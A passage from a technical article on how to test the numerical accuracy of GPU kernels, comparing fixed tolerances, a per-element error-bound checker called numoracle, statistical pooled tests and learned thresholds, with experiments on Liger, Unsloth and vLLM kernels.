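(|actual − expected| − atol) / max|expected| ≤ rtol.

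Scaling the tolerance by the largest value avoids false alarms on elements near zero, but the test can then hardly detect errors in those elements. If the largest value is 10 and rtol is 1%, any element can be off by up to 0.1 and still pass. In its module tests, AWS logs failures of this check without failing the test.

The formula proposed for AMD's aiter, described earlier, also scales atol to the largest output. It does well on rows that magnify rounding errors, because their large outputs raise atol. Shi found no false alarms in 360 runs on near-degenerate rows. But the formula doesn't account for cancellation, because it uses only the outputs.

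### How numoracle calculates a bound

Shi's checker, numoracle, first presented in October 2026, calculates a separate error bound for every output element. The tester writes a reference that resembles ordinary PyTorch code but states which format each operation rounds to. These annotations make up the precision plan. The checker runs the reference in float64 on the same inputs as the kernel and tracks an estimate of the possible error in each value.

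The estimate has two parts. D is a worst-case limit for errors that need not cancel, such as those from truncating tensor cores or approximate math functions. The rest consists of rounding errors that numoracle treats as random, with an average of zero. It updates the estimate after each operation:

- Rounding a value v adds an error of up to u·(|v| + E), where E is the error that v may already contain.
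- Addition combines the errors of its inputs. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.
- A function f multiplies the incoming error by |f′(v)|. numoracle then adds allowances for the function's curvature and the math library's inaccuracy.
- A sum of n terms adds an error of about √n·u times the total size of the terms.

At the end, the allowed error for an element is

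B = D + min(W, λR), with λ = √(2·ln(8N/δ)).

W is the largest total the random errors could reach if they all had the same sign, and R is their combined size if they partly cancel. N is the number of output elements, and δ is the chance of a false alarm in one kernel call, which Shi sets to one in a million.

An RMSNorm kernel without weights might process 1,024 rows of 4,096 numbers, calculating in fp32 and rounding to bf16 only when it stores the result. For these sizes λ is about 7.9, so the sum of squares can have a relative error of 7.9 × 64 × 2^-24, or 0.003%. The reciprocal square root halves this to 0.0015%, and the other fp32 steps add little. The final store can add 0.39%, so nearly all of the bound comes from this rounding. The total bound is about a quarter of PyTorch's default rtol for bf16.

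The value of δ is a probability under the model, which assumes that rounding errors average to zero. numoracle also has a fixed-input mode, which drops this assumption and replaces λR with W throughout. This makes the bounds 2.2 to 2.8 times as wide for matrix products in 8-bit and 4-bit formats, and 4.4 times as wide for cross-entropy, a common loss function.

Both modes depend on how accurate the hardware is. Before testing on a new GPU or compiler version, numoracle spends less than a minute running each math function on about four million inputs and measuring how the tensor cores add. These measurements can miss a rare case. Shi found that small products next to one very large product caused almost twice the error that an earlier version of the model allowed. The revised model covered all 240 configurations in the stress test.

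### One rounding error in many places

A kernel often rounds a number once and then broadcasts it, using it for a whole row or column. Every copy has the same rounding error, so the errors cannot cancel if the kernel later adds the copies together.

numoracle labels each random error with the dimensions along which it may repeat. When it sums along one of those dimensions, it adds the repeated errors directly. In the earlier example of a rounded scalar multiplied by 4,096 ones, where the correct kernel is off by 8, this raises the bound from 1.42 to 17.1.

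Errors can recombine after separate operations, and numoracle also has to track these. For example, if both factors in a product contain the same rounding error, it adds a term for the product of the two errors. It can safely omit that term when all the roundings in one factor come before those in the other. Keeping the term would make the bounds for 4-bit matrix products 11% to 13% wider.

### The rounding-interval check

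numoracle checks each output in two ways. The bound check requires |o − v| ≤ B. The rounding-interval check uses the fact that rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. If the value before the final store lies within B⁻ of v⁻, then the stored value must satisfy

fl(v⁻ − B⁻) ≤ o ≤ fl(v⁻ + B⁻),

where fl rounds to the output format.

Suppose the exact value is 1.7545 and the error before the store is at most 0.00003. The nearest bf16 numbers are 1.75 and 1.7578125, and their midpoint is 1.75390625. Every value from 1.75447 to 1.75453 is above the midpoint, so a correct store can only produce 1.7578125.

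A truncating store returns 1.75, which is wrong by 0.0045. PyTorch's default tolerance would allow an error of 0.028 here. numoracle's bound check would also accept 1.75, because the bound includes u·|v|, or about 0.0069, for the final rounding. Only the interval check rejects it. If the exact value were 1.7539, the range would include the halfway point and the check would have to accept both neighbours.

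The bound check is less strict than the interval check because u·|v| is about half an ulp when |v| is just above a power of two and grows to almost a full ulp just below the next one. When B⁻ is tiny and the values are spread evenly between two powers of two, the bound check rejects about a quarter of truncated elements and the interval check about half. Over a large tensor, either check will usually find the fault. When Shi turned off the interval check, numoracle missed the truncating store in about 16% of the runs where it had caught one in a Liger or Unsloth kernel, but it still caught every faulty kernel at least once.

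### False alarms and detected faults

Shi tested 13 Triton operators from Liger-Kernel, vLLM and Unsloth, a library for fine-tuning language models. The operators ran in bf16, fp16 and fp32 on an RTX PRO 6000 and an A100. On each GPU, numoracle passed all 3,960 runs of the original kernels and all 30,000 runs of harmless variants, which had changes such as a different block size or order of addition.

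This is good evidence that the bounds are wide enough for these kernels, but it does not confirm a false-alarm rate of one in a million. Even if all 33,960 runs were independent, the rule of three would only put an upper limit of about one in 11,000 on the rate, and many of the runs used the same inputs. Shi also repaired some of the rules after the main experiments and repeated only some of the runs.

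To measure detection, Shi used seven rules to plant one fault at a time. The faults included extra roundings, truncating stores, less precise accumulators and shifted masks at the end of a row. After excluding mutants that crashed or never changed the output, 124 remained. A test detected a mutant if it failed the mutant and passed the correct kernel on the same input. The table combines the results for the three libraries:

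| Test | Mutants detected (of 124) | False alarms, main inputs | False alarms, near-degenerate rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| numoracle | 116 | 0% | 0% |
| aiter formula, f = 1 | 83 | 18% | 0% |
| Libraries' own tolerances | 77 | 8% | 15% |
| atol = rtol = 0.01 | 76 | 6% | 24% |
| PyTorch defaults | 59 | 34% | 47% |

PyTorch's defaults did worst partly because of how Shi counted detections. The defaults failed every correct vLLM run, so they could not count as detecting any of the 44 vLLM mutants. The gap between numoracle and the other tests was largest for truncating stores. In Liger, numoracle detected all 11, while the best of the other tests detected three.

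Three of numoracle's eight misses were misplaced epsilons, and three were vLLM mutants whose largest error was exactly the same as the correct kernel's. Another was a change to Unsloth's rotary embedding that made the output more accurate, so missing it did no harm. The last was an extra rounding in Liger's loss.

numoracle flagged 43% of faulty Liger kernel runs with fp32 outputs, compared with 85% of those with bf16 outputs. Its allowance for approximate math functions is large compared with an fp32 rounding error. When the epsilon was in the wrong place, the largest fp32 error was typically 5 to 13 times that of the correct kernel but still reached at most 52% of the bound. PyTorch's default tolerances caught these faults on some fp32 inputs.

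### Comparison with 400 tuned tolerances

Most developers would adjust a default tolerance before relying on it, so Shi also compared numoracle with 400 tuned configurations. Shi chose tolerances that the correct kernels would pass on Gaussian inputs of one shape, generated with ten random seeds. Each configuration had one tolerance per operator or one per output, and used a PyTorch or float64 reference. Shi then widened the tolerances by factors of up to 16.

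| Liger faults detected | Main inputs (of 53) | Near-degenerate rows (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| numoracle, no false alarms | 50 | 22 |
| Best tuned tolerance, up to 1% false alarms | 31 | 16 |
| Best tuned tolerance, up to 10% false alarms | 42 | 20 |

The tuned tolerances do poorly because the false-alarm limits apply to every group of inputs. To detect 50 of the main faults, a tuned configuration had to fail at least 12% of correct runs on the main inputs and 35% on near-degenerate rows. Under the 1% limit, the best configuration detected 22 of 27 faults for Unsloth and 36 of 44 for vLLM, while numoracle detected 25 and 41, though both differences could be due to chance.

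A fixed tolerance can work just as well if the inputs never change. Shi chose the best tolerance for each operator and format after seeing all the faults and correct runs. These tolerances detected 52 of the 53 Liger faults with no false alarms on the main inputs, but they wrongly rejected 70% of correct runs on near-degenerate rows.

Sarkar has proposed setting the tolerance to 1.5 times the 95th percentile of the errors in earlier correct runs. In Shi's experiments, 31% to 41% of later correct runs still exceeded this tolerance.

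### Real bugs

Shi also ran seven past versions of Liger and Unsloth kernels, each before and after a fix. In the table, a detection means the old version failed the test and the new one passed it on the same input. The tuned tolerance comes from Gaussian inputs and a PyTorch reference.

| Fault | numoracle detections | Tuned tolerance detections | Tuned tolerance false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
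| LayerNorm: row statistics saved in low precision | 40 of 40 | 35 | 5 |
| Liger RMSNorm: misplaced conversions to fp32 | 149 of 160 | 152 | 8 |
| Linear layer with loss: low-precision projection | 128 of 200 | 1 | 101 |
| Liger cross-entropy: early low-precision store | 49 of 80 | 46 | 3 |
| Unsloth cross-entropy: padding mask not restored | 120 of 120 | 83 | 37 |
| Unsloth RMSNorm: gradients with an unusual memory layout | 440 of 560 | 410 | 34 |
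| GEGLU: missing intermediate rounding | 0 of 80 | 74 | 6 |

numoracle never failed a corrected kernel. It missed the GEGLU change because that kernel was already accurate, and the developers changed it only to match Hugging Face's rounding. numoracle has a parity mode for this purpose, in which the tester includes the other program's roundings in the reference. The bound in that mode was still too wide to show the difference.

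The result for the linear layer depends heavily on the format and hardware. On the RTX PRO 6000, numoracle detected nearly all the bf16 cases but only 14 of the 80 in fp16. On the A100, the total number of cases detected fell from 128 to 86, because the model allows more error for that chip's shorter blocks of products.

numoracle also caught both Mamba2 bugs in vLLM, the second of them in 83 of 90 runs without failing the corrected kernel. Together, these tests cover nine historical changes, of which numoracle detected eight.

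### Inconclusive results and cost

numoracle returns "inconclusive" if it cannot calculate a finite bound, for instance when a divisor might be zero or a value might overflow. In tests on unusual inputs, this happened in 634 of 17,016 runs of correct kernels and harmless variants, or 3.7%. All of these were GEGLU or SwiGLU runs in fp16, with outputs close to the format's largest value.

A team has to decide in advance what to do with such results. Treating them as passes would leave a gap in testing where overflow is likely. It would be safer to have someone review them or to repeat the test with smaller inputs, while keeping a separate test for overflow.

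On the RTX PRO 6000, a forward and backward pass through a Liger kernel takes about 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds. Checking its outputs takes 5 to 14 milliseconds, a median of 83 times as long as the kernel. Calculating the reference and its bounds takes about 11 milliseconds more. Together, these steps are too slow to run during training, but a test could check 1,000 inputs in about 20 seconds.

The precision plan is probably the larger burden. The Liger references have only 10 to 29 lines each, but whoever writes one has to know every place where a correct kernel may round. One of Shi's early plans treated a bf16 product as fp32 and caused a false alarm. The opposite mistake, treating an fp32 product as bf16, would have made the bound too wide, and no failed test would have revealed it.

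### The single-run limit

If a specification allows a kernel to add fp16 numbers in any order with an fp16 accumulator, a correct kernel can return either 2048 or 2050 for the inputs 2048, 1 and 1. A faulty kernel that ignores the last two numbers also returns 2048, so any test that rejects this output would also reject some correct kernels.

This is a case of the formal limit that Shi states. If a test accepts every output that correct kernels can produce for an input x, a set called L(x), it must also pass a faulty kernel whose output for x is in that set.

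Different inputs may still expose the fault. With the inputs 1, 1 and 1, the faulty kernel returns 1 instead of 3. Checking more of the output can also help. Two faults in Liger's cross-entropy kernel changed the losses of individual rows, but the effect disappeared when the kernel returned only their average. numoracle found both when the kernel returned every row's loss.

In its default mode, numoracle rejects some outputs in L(x), because it excludes combinations of rounding errors that are extremely unlikely under the model. It also accepts some outputs outside L(x), because it checks each element separately. For example, a tensor passes if every element is at the low end of its interval, even if no correct kernel could produce all those values together. Pooling evidence over many elements or runs might reveal such a pattern.

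### Faults designed to fit the bound

The planted faults were simple edits made by fixed rules, and nobody adjusted them to avoid detection. The 94% detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how often the checker would detect a fault designed to stay within the bound. If the checker is public, an attacker could run it and submit only a change that passes.

How much such an attacker could hide depends on the kernel. In the RMSNorm example above, the error before the final store is at most about 0.0015%. A kernel that made every result larger by much more than that would push some values across a halfway point, and the interval check would fail it. PyTorch's default tolerance would allow an increase of 1.2%, about 800 times as much.

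The advantage is much smaller if the precision plan allows another bf16 rounding before the store, such as the one Liger's RMSNorm does before applying the weights. The error before the store can then reach about 0.4%, and numoracle usually has to accept two or three neighbouring bf16 numbers. A kernel that always output the smallest acceptable number would pass every time, though its results would be about 0.4% too low on average.

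For fp32 outputs, numoracle's bound can be looser than a fixed tolerance. In the same RMSNorm example with an fp32 store, it allows an error of about 0.000015 for an output of 1, while PyTorch's default allows 0.000011. Real kernels usually make much smaller errors than this, because they add long rows in many short pieces.

The plan also needs protection, because adding one low-precision rounding to it can let a harmful change pass the test, just as a larger atol would. But the edit looks like documentation of how the kernel works, so a reviewer should approve the plan separately from the kernel and ask for a reason whenever a contributor changes a format in it to a less precise one. Shi leaves automatic comparison of plans with compiled kernels to future work.

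Veit recommends calibrating each test with a faulty kernel that passes basic checks, such as an attention kernel that secretly computes softmax in fp16. If the test can't distinguish the faulty kernel from a correct one, it is too weak. Measuring resistance to sabotage would also require faulty kernels written by someone who knows the bound and tries to stay within it, and Shi's experiments did not include any of these.

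## Statistical tests over many elements and runs

A kernel can pass every element-by-element check while always returning the smallest number its error bound allows. Nearly all its errors would have the same sign, whereas the errors of correct rounding mostly cancel, so averaging the errors would expose it. Statistical tests pool many elements or runs to look for patterns like this.

### What the largest error leaves out

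Suppose a bf16 kernel produces a 4,096 × 4,096 output and adds 0.01 ulp to every result before the final store. The largest error among the 16.8 million elements rises from 0.50 ulp to 0.51, which no practical tolerance would catch. The average error rises from almost zero to 0.01 ulp. If the rounding errors are independent, that increase is about 140 times the standard error of the average.

The average signed error detects a constant offset well but can miss a scale error. If a kernel makes every result 1% larger in magnitude, positive results come out too high and negative ones too low, so the errors cancel in a tensor that has both. The tester can avoid this by reversing the sign of the error wherever the expected value is negative. The new average, the magnitude bias, measures whether results lie too far from zero or too close to it. It also exposes a store that truncates.

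Some faults leave both averages at zero. An extra intermediate rounding to bf16, for example, adds errors of both signs but roughly doubles the variance of a bf16 kernel's errors. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, the measured variance typically shifts by only about 3% by chance, so a doubling is easy to detect.

To detect a fault confined to one part of the tensor, a tester has to average the errors by position. If a kernel mishandles the last column of a matrix with 4,096 columns, the overall average hardly changes, but the average for that column does. A tester can also compare the errors with the size of the inputs, which would reveal an exponential function that becomes inaccurate for large inputs.

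### How many elements the test needs

Assume for now that the errors are independent, with standard deviation σ, and that a correct kernel's errors average zero. The average of N errors then has a standard deviation of σ/√N. The test fails a kernel if its average error is more than z_α·σ/√N away from zero. Setting z_α to 3.29 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, counting both directions.

A bias of b moves the centre of the distribution from zero to b. To catch it 95% of the time, the threshold must lie at least z_β = 1.645 standard deviations below b:

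b ≥ (z_α + z_β)·σ/√N.

Solving for N gives the sample size:

N ≈ (z_α + z_β)²·σ²/b².

Rounding to nearest spreads the error evenly over an interval one ulp wide, so the error has a standard deviation of 1/√12 ulp, or about 0.29 ulp. The table applies the formula to bf16 outputs between 1 and 2.

| Fault | Average shift | Elements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Truncating store | 0.5 ulp | 8 |
| Small offset | 0.01 ulp | 20,000 |
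| Offset of 0.00001, equal to PyTorch's default atol | 0.0013 ulp | 1.2 million |

With all 16.8 million elements, the test could detect a shift of 0.00035 ulp, or about 0.000003. PyTorch's default tolerance allows an error almost 6,000 times as large for an output of 1. The test can also detect a scale error of 0.001% with about 620,000 elements. The default tolerance passes every element of a kernel whose results are 1.2% too large.

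On these figures, a single large output would reveal almost any consistent bias. The difficulty is that both assumptions behind the formula can fail.

### Errors that are not independent

In an RMSNorm kernel, every element in a row shares the rounding error of that row's scale factor. Suppose the outputs are in fp32 and this shared error accounts for half the variance, so that the magnitude errors of any two elements in a row have a correlation ρ of 0.5. If the rows have length n, the N elements carry as much information as

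N / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. For 4,096 rows of 4,096 elements, that is about 8,200, too few to detect a shift of 0.01 ulp reliably.

False alarms are the more serious problem. A test that treated all 16.8 million elements as independent would underestimate the natural variation of the average by a factor of 45. It would then fail a correct kernel about 94% of the time instead of the intended 0.1%.

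The tester can avoid this by treating each run on fresh inputs as one observation. The test computes the average error of each run and estimates the natural variation from the differences between runs. Correlations within a run then don't distort the estimate, but the sample size becomes the number of runs, which is usually in the hundreds.

### Correct kernels are biased too

The other assumption, that a correct kernel's errors average zero, becomes a bigger problem as the sample grows, because a test with enough samples will detect any bias, even a small and legitimate one. In Shi's GPU experiments, correct normalisation kernels had a magnitude bias of the same sign in 56% to 64% of runs, compared with the 50% expected from errors symmetric about zero. If the true share is 60%, a test that counts signs at a 0.1% false-alarm rate will usually reject the correct kernel after about 600 runs.

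The correct gradient kernel for Unsloth's rotary embeddings deviated from the float64 reference in the same direction in every run, so a sign test would reject it after 11 runs. Tensor cores that truncate their running sums are another legitimate source of bias.

A pooled test therefore has to allow some bias. If correct kernels can have an average error of up to b₀, the test should fail a kernel only when its average is clearly larger than b₀. The sample size becomes

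N ≈ (z_α + z_β)²·σ²/(b − b₀)².

With an allowance of b₀ = 0.05 ulp, detecting a bias of 0.06 ulp still takes about 20,000 independent elements. A bias of 0.04 ulp passes however large the sample is, so the allowance creates a new form of headroom.

For matrix products, the tester can measure the hardware's bias directly, as Shi does in a calibration step with sums of 256 to 16,384 positive terms. Shi leaves pooled tests to future work.

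Some evidence suggests that statistical tests over many runs would be useful. Two of the truncating stores that Shi's checker missed in vLLM kernels were biased toward zero in 95% to 97% of runs. If a correct kernel is biased toward zero in at most 64% of runs, about 40 runs would be enough to tell the two apart. But the 64% figure comes from normalisation kernels, and the vLLM kernels perform a different operation, so a tester would first have to measure how often the correct version of the same kernel is biased toward zero.

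### Comparing with a trusted kernel

A tester who has an older kernel can run it and the kernel under test on the same inputs and average the differences between their outputs. Any bias they share cancels, so the tester does not need to know how large it is.

This comparison also needs fewer elements. Suppose two correct bf16 kernels differ on 1% of their outputs, by one ulp in either direction. The standard deviation of the differences is then 0.1 ulp instead of 0.29, and about 2,400 independent elements are enough to detect a shift of 0.01 ulp.

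However, a fault that both kernels share also cancels. A legitimate move to new hardware can change the bias, for example from an A100 that truncates to an AMD chip that rounds to nearest. If testers compare each release only with the one before it, many small shifts can add up, as they did in the Vancouver index. Ten changes of 0.01 ulp in the same direction make a bias of 0.1 ulp, although each could pass a test that allowed 0.02 ulp. Keeping one old version as a permanent baseline prevents this.

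### The cost of running thousands of tests

A library might test 20 operators in three formats and ten shapes, and compute five statistics for each combination. That makes 3,000 tests. If each has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a correct library will produce an average of three false alarms per run of the suite. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 95%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the rate for a suite of 3,000 tests at 0.1%, each test must have a rate of one in three million. This raises z_α from 3.29 to about 5.1 and nearly doubles the sample size needed to detect a shift of 0.01 ulp, from 20,000 to 38,000.

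The same correction applies to averages by position. A test on a single column of 4,096 independent errors can detect a shift of 0.022 ulp. If the test checks all 4,096 columns, the smallest shift it can reliably detect rises to 0.031 ulp.

Shi's error bounds already include a correction of this kind, because the factor λ grows with the number of output elements, from 5.6 for one to 7.9 for four million. The choice of budget matters little. When Shi raised it from one in a million to one in a thousand, the checker caught 21 more of the over 26,000 runs in which a fault changed the output, and it detected the same number of faulty kernels.

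The correction costs more when each observation is a whole run on an expensive model. A team might then rerun any failed test with fresh inputs and reject the kernel only if the test fails again. This reduces a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to one in a million. If each test catches a fault 95% of the time, both still catch it about 90% of the time.

The team has to set the number of reruns in advance. If a contributor can keep rerunning the suite until it passes, the same fault has a 64% chance of getting through within 20 attempts.

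### Thresholds learned from correct runs

Many teams would rather measure the errors of correct kernels than model them. Shi describes FLEX, a 2021 tool for repairing flaky machine-learning tests. It sets thresholds using extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates how large the rare extremes of a quantity are likely to be from those already seen.

*Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) tests a simpler rule, which sets a separate atol for each operator and number format at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of the largest errors in correct runs. For attention in fp16, this rule lowers the atol from 0.05 to 0.000023.

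Across seven faulty kernels, the share of runs that failed rose from 73.2% to 82.4%. Detection improved most for softmax padding faults, including one whose detection rate in fp16 rose from 28% to 66%. Correct kernels, which had never failed under the old tolerances, now failed 20 of 1,882 runs, or 1.1%.

That rate is probably too optimistic, because Sarkar set the thresholds and measured the false alarms on the same runs, all from one GPU model. Shi applied the rule to other kernels in two ways, once with thresholds from separate Gaussian inputs and once with thresholds from the test runs themselves. These are the shares of correct runs that failed:

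| Source of the thresholds | Liger | Unsloth | vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Gaussian inputs | 32% | 31% | 41% |
| The test runs themselves | 2.5% | 2.2% | 4.6% |

The rule is the same in both rows, so most of the false alarms come from the change in inputs. Near-degenerate rows produced even more false alarms, with at least 88% of correct runs failing in both cases.

In *MKEvolve*, Yoo, Saha and colleagues (2026) show that learned thresholds depend strongly on the inputs. They measured the largest error of a correct fp32 product of two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices with normally distributed entries. The error was about 0.0002 for a standard deviation of 1, about 0.00000002 for 0.01, and about 0.02 for 10. An absolute threshold learned from the first set of inputs would be 10,000 times too loose for the second and 100 times too strict for the third.

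MKEvolve uses language models to write a large kernel as a set of smaller ones, which makes it possible to check each intermediate result. In one experiment, Yoo and colleagues ran correct code 20 times and set the tolerance for each step to the largest error they had seen plus three standard deviations. They then planted 11 faults in an attention layer and a feed-forward layer and ran each fault 20 times. For comparison, they also checked only the final output, using the best fixed tolerance that did not reject correct code. The bf16 results were:

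| Fault | Runs caught, final output only | Runs caught, learned threshold at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax without subtracting the maximum | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| LayerNorm without subtracting the mean | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Approximate GELU | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| bf16 accumulator in attention | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| bf16 accumulator in the feed-forward layer | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Each of the six other faults | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

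Neither method failed a correct bf16 run. The experiment changed the threshold and the point at which the check was made at the same time, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Checking each step probably helped a great deal, since later operations can dampen an earlier error.

Neither method ever caught the bf16 accumulators, although both caught the same faults every time in fp32. In bf16, the smallest error of the faulty code was below the largest error of the correct code, so no threshold on the largest error could separate them perfectly. Testing the variance might work better because it uses every element, but Yoo and colleagues compared only the largest errors.

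Twenty runs is also a small sample for estimating an extreme value. If the threshold were the largest error in 20 correct runs, the next correct run on similar inputs would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of exceeding it. The three extra standard deviations reduce this risk but make the threshold sensitive to a single odd run. If one of the 20 runs has an error far larger than the rest, the tolerance is about 1.7 times that error. Sarkar's percentile mostly ignores a single outlier. With either rule, whoever chooses the calibration runs also controls the tolerance, so those runs need the same review as the test.

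V-ABFT, which Shi also describes, uses estimated variances to set thresholds for matrix checksums in mixed precision. Adding up the rows of A and multiplying the resulting row by B gives the column sums of A·B. The checksum test compares these with the column sums of the actual output, which takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. Rounding makes the two differ slightly, so the test needs a threshold.

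Column sums are good at revealing a consistent bias, since 4,096 errors of the same sign add up, but they miss errors that cancel within a column. V-ABFT is meant to detect hardware faults and checks one matrix product at a time. Sarkar notes that analytical bounds of this type need a separate derivation for each operator.

### How climate modellers test a new compiler

Developers of climate models face a similar problem when they change the compiler or the computer. Tiny rounding differences grow until two runs of the same model produce different weather, so comparing them value by value is pointless.

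The ensemble consistency test for the Community Earth System Model compares distributions instead. The developers run the trusted version many times with tiny changes to the initial temperatures and summarise each run by the global averages of its variables. Many of these averages rise and fall together, so the test converts them into uncorrelated combinations called principal components. It then checks whether a few runs of the new version fall within the normal range of the trusted runs.

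A kernel team could build an ensemble from correct kernels with different tile sizes and orders of addition, like the harmless variants in Shi's experiments. The team could then measure how much the mean, variance and per-position averages of their errors vary among correct kernels, as well as any bias those kernels share.

The ensemble has to contain every kind of variation the team wants to accept. If all its members ran on one chip, a correct kernel on another chip could fail the test. But adding a kernel with a low-precision accumulator would widen the normal range and let similar faults pass.

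### An adversary who knows the threshold

In all the experiments above, the faults were accidents or simple edits. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested thresholds against a simulated adversary who knew them. TAO is a protocol for checking a neural network that someone else runs. If a customer or another challenger disputes the result, the protocol narrows the disagreement to a single operator and checks that operator's output.

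TAO's learned thresholds cover the whole distribution of errors. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs per model on several types of GPU and compared each operator's outputs between every pair. For each comparison, they recorded the errors at a series of percentiles from the 1st to the 100th. The threshold at each percentile is three times the largest error recorded there. An operator fails if too many of its elements have moderately large errors, even when none exceeds the threshold at the 100th percentile.

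The researchers also calculated two theoretical bounds for each operator, a worst-case bound and a tighter one that assumes random rounding errors. The adversary changed intermediate results within the permitted errors, and succeeded if the model's prediction changed to a chosen alternative. The alternatives were divided into five groups, from nearly tied with the original prediction to far behind it, and the table gives the highest success rate in any group.

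| Model | Learned thresholds | Probabilistic bounds | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0% | 0% | 58.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 2.4% | 12.6% |

For the two language models, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, the learned thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case bounds. They caused no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs, which limits the false-alarm rate on similar inputs to about 0.3%.

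These results are good evidence that a mathematically valid bound can still leave an adversary too much room. The zeros are weaker evidence of safety, because they come from one method of attack on three models, and a better method might succeed. Even the failed attempts under the widest learned thresholds closed as much as 12% of the gap between the original prediction and the alternative. An adversary who wanted only to make a model slightly worse would not need to change any particular prediction.

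An adversary could also exploit the fact that a statistical test is extremely sensitive to the pattern it looks for but almost insensitive to others. Suppose a kernel adds 0.01 ulp to half of its 16.8 million outputs and subtracts 0.01 ulp from the other half, which leaves the average error at zero. A tester who knew which outputs were in each half could reverse the signs of the errors in one half and find an average about 140 standard deviations from zero. If the tester guessed the pattern at random, the expected deviation would be only about 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from chance.

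The variance would rise by about 0.12%. A sample this large could detect the increase if the errors were independent and every correct kernel had nearly the same variance, but a specification that allows one more bf16 rounding lets a correct kernel's variance double. The pattern could still matter if the next layer's weights happened to align with it, because the small errors would then add instead of cancelling.

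Averages are also poor at finding rare errors. If one element among 16.8 million is wrong by 1,000 ulps, the average moves by only 0.00006 ulp, a sixth of the smallest shift the test can reliably detect. An ordinary tolerance test in bf16 would catch that error, so statistical tests have to run alongside element-by-element checks. If the fault appears only on an input that the tester never generates, pooling a thousand runs won't reveal it.
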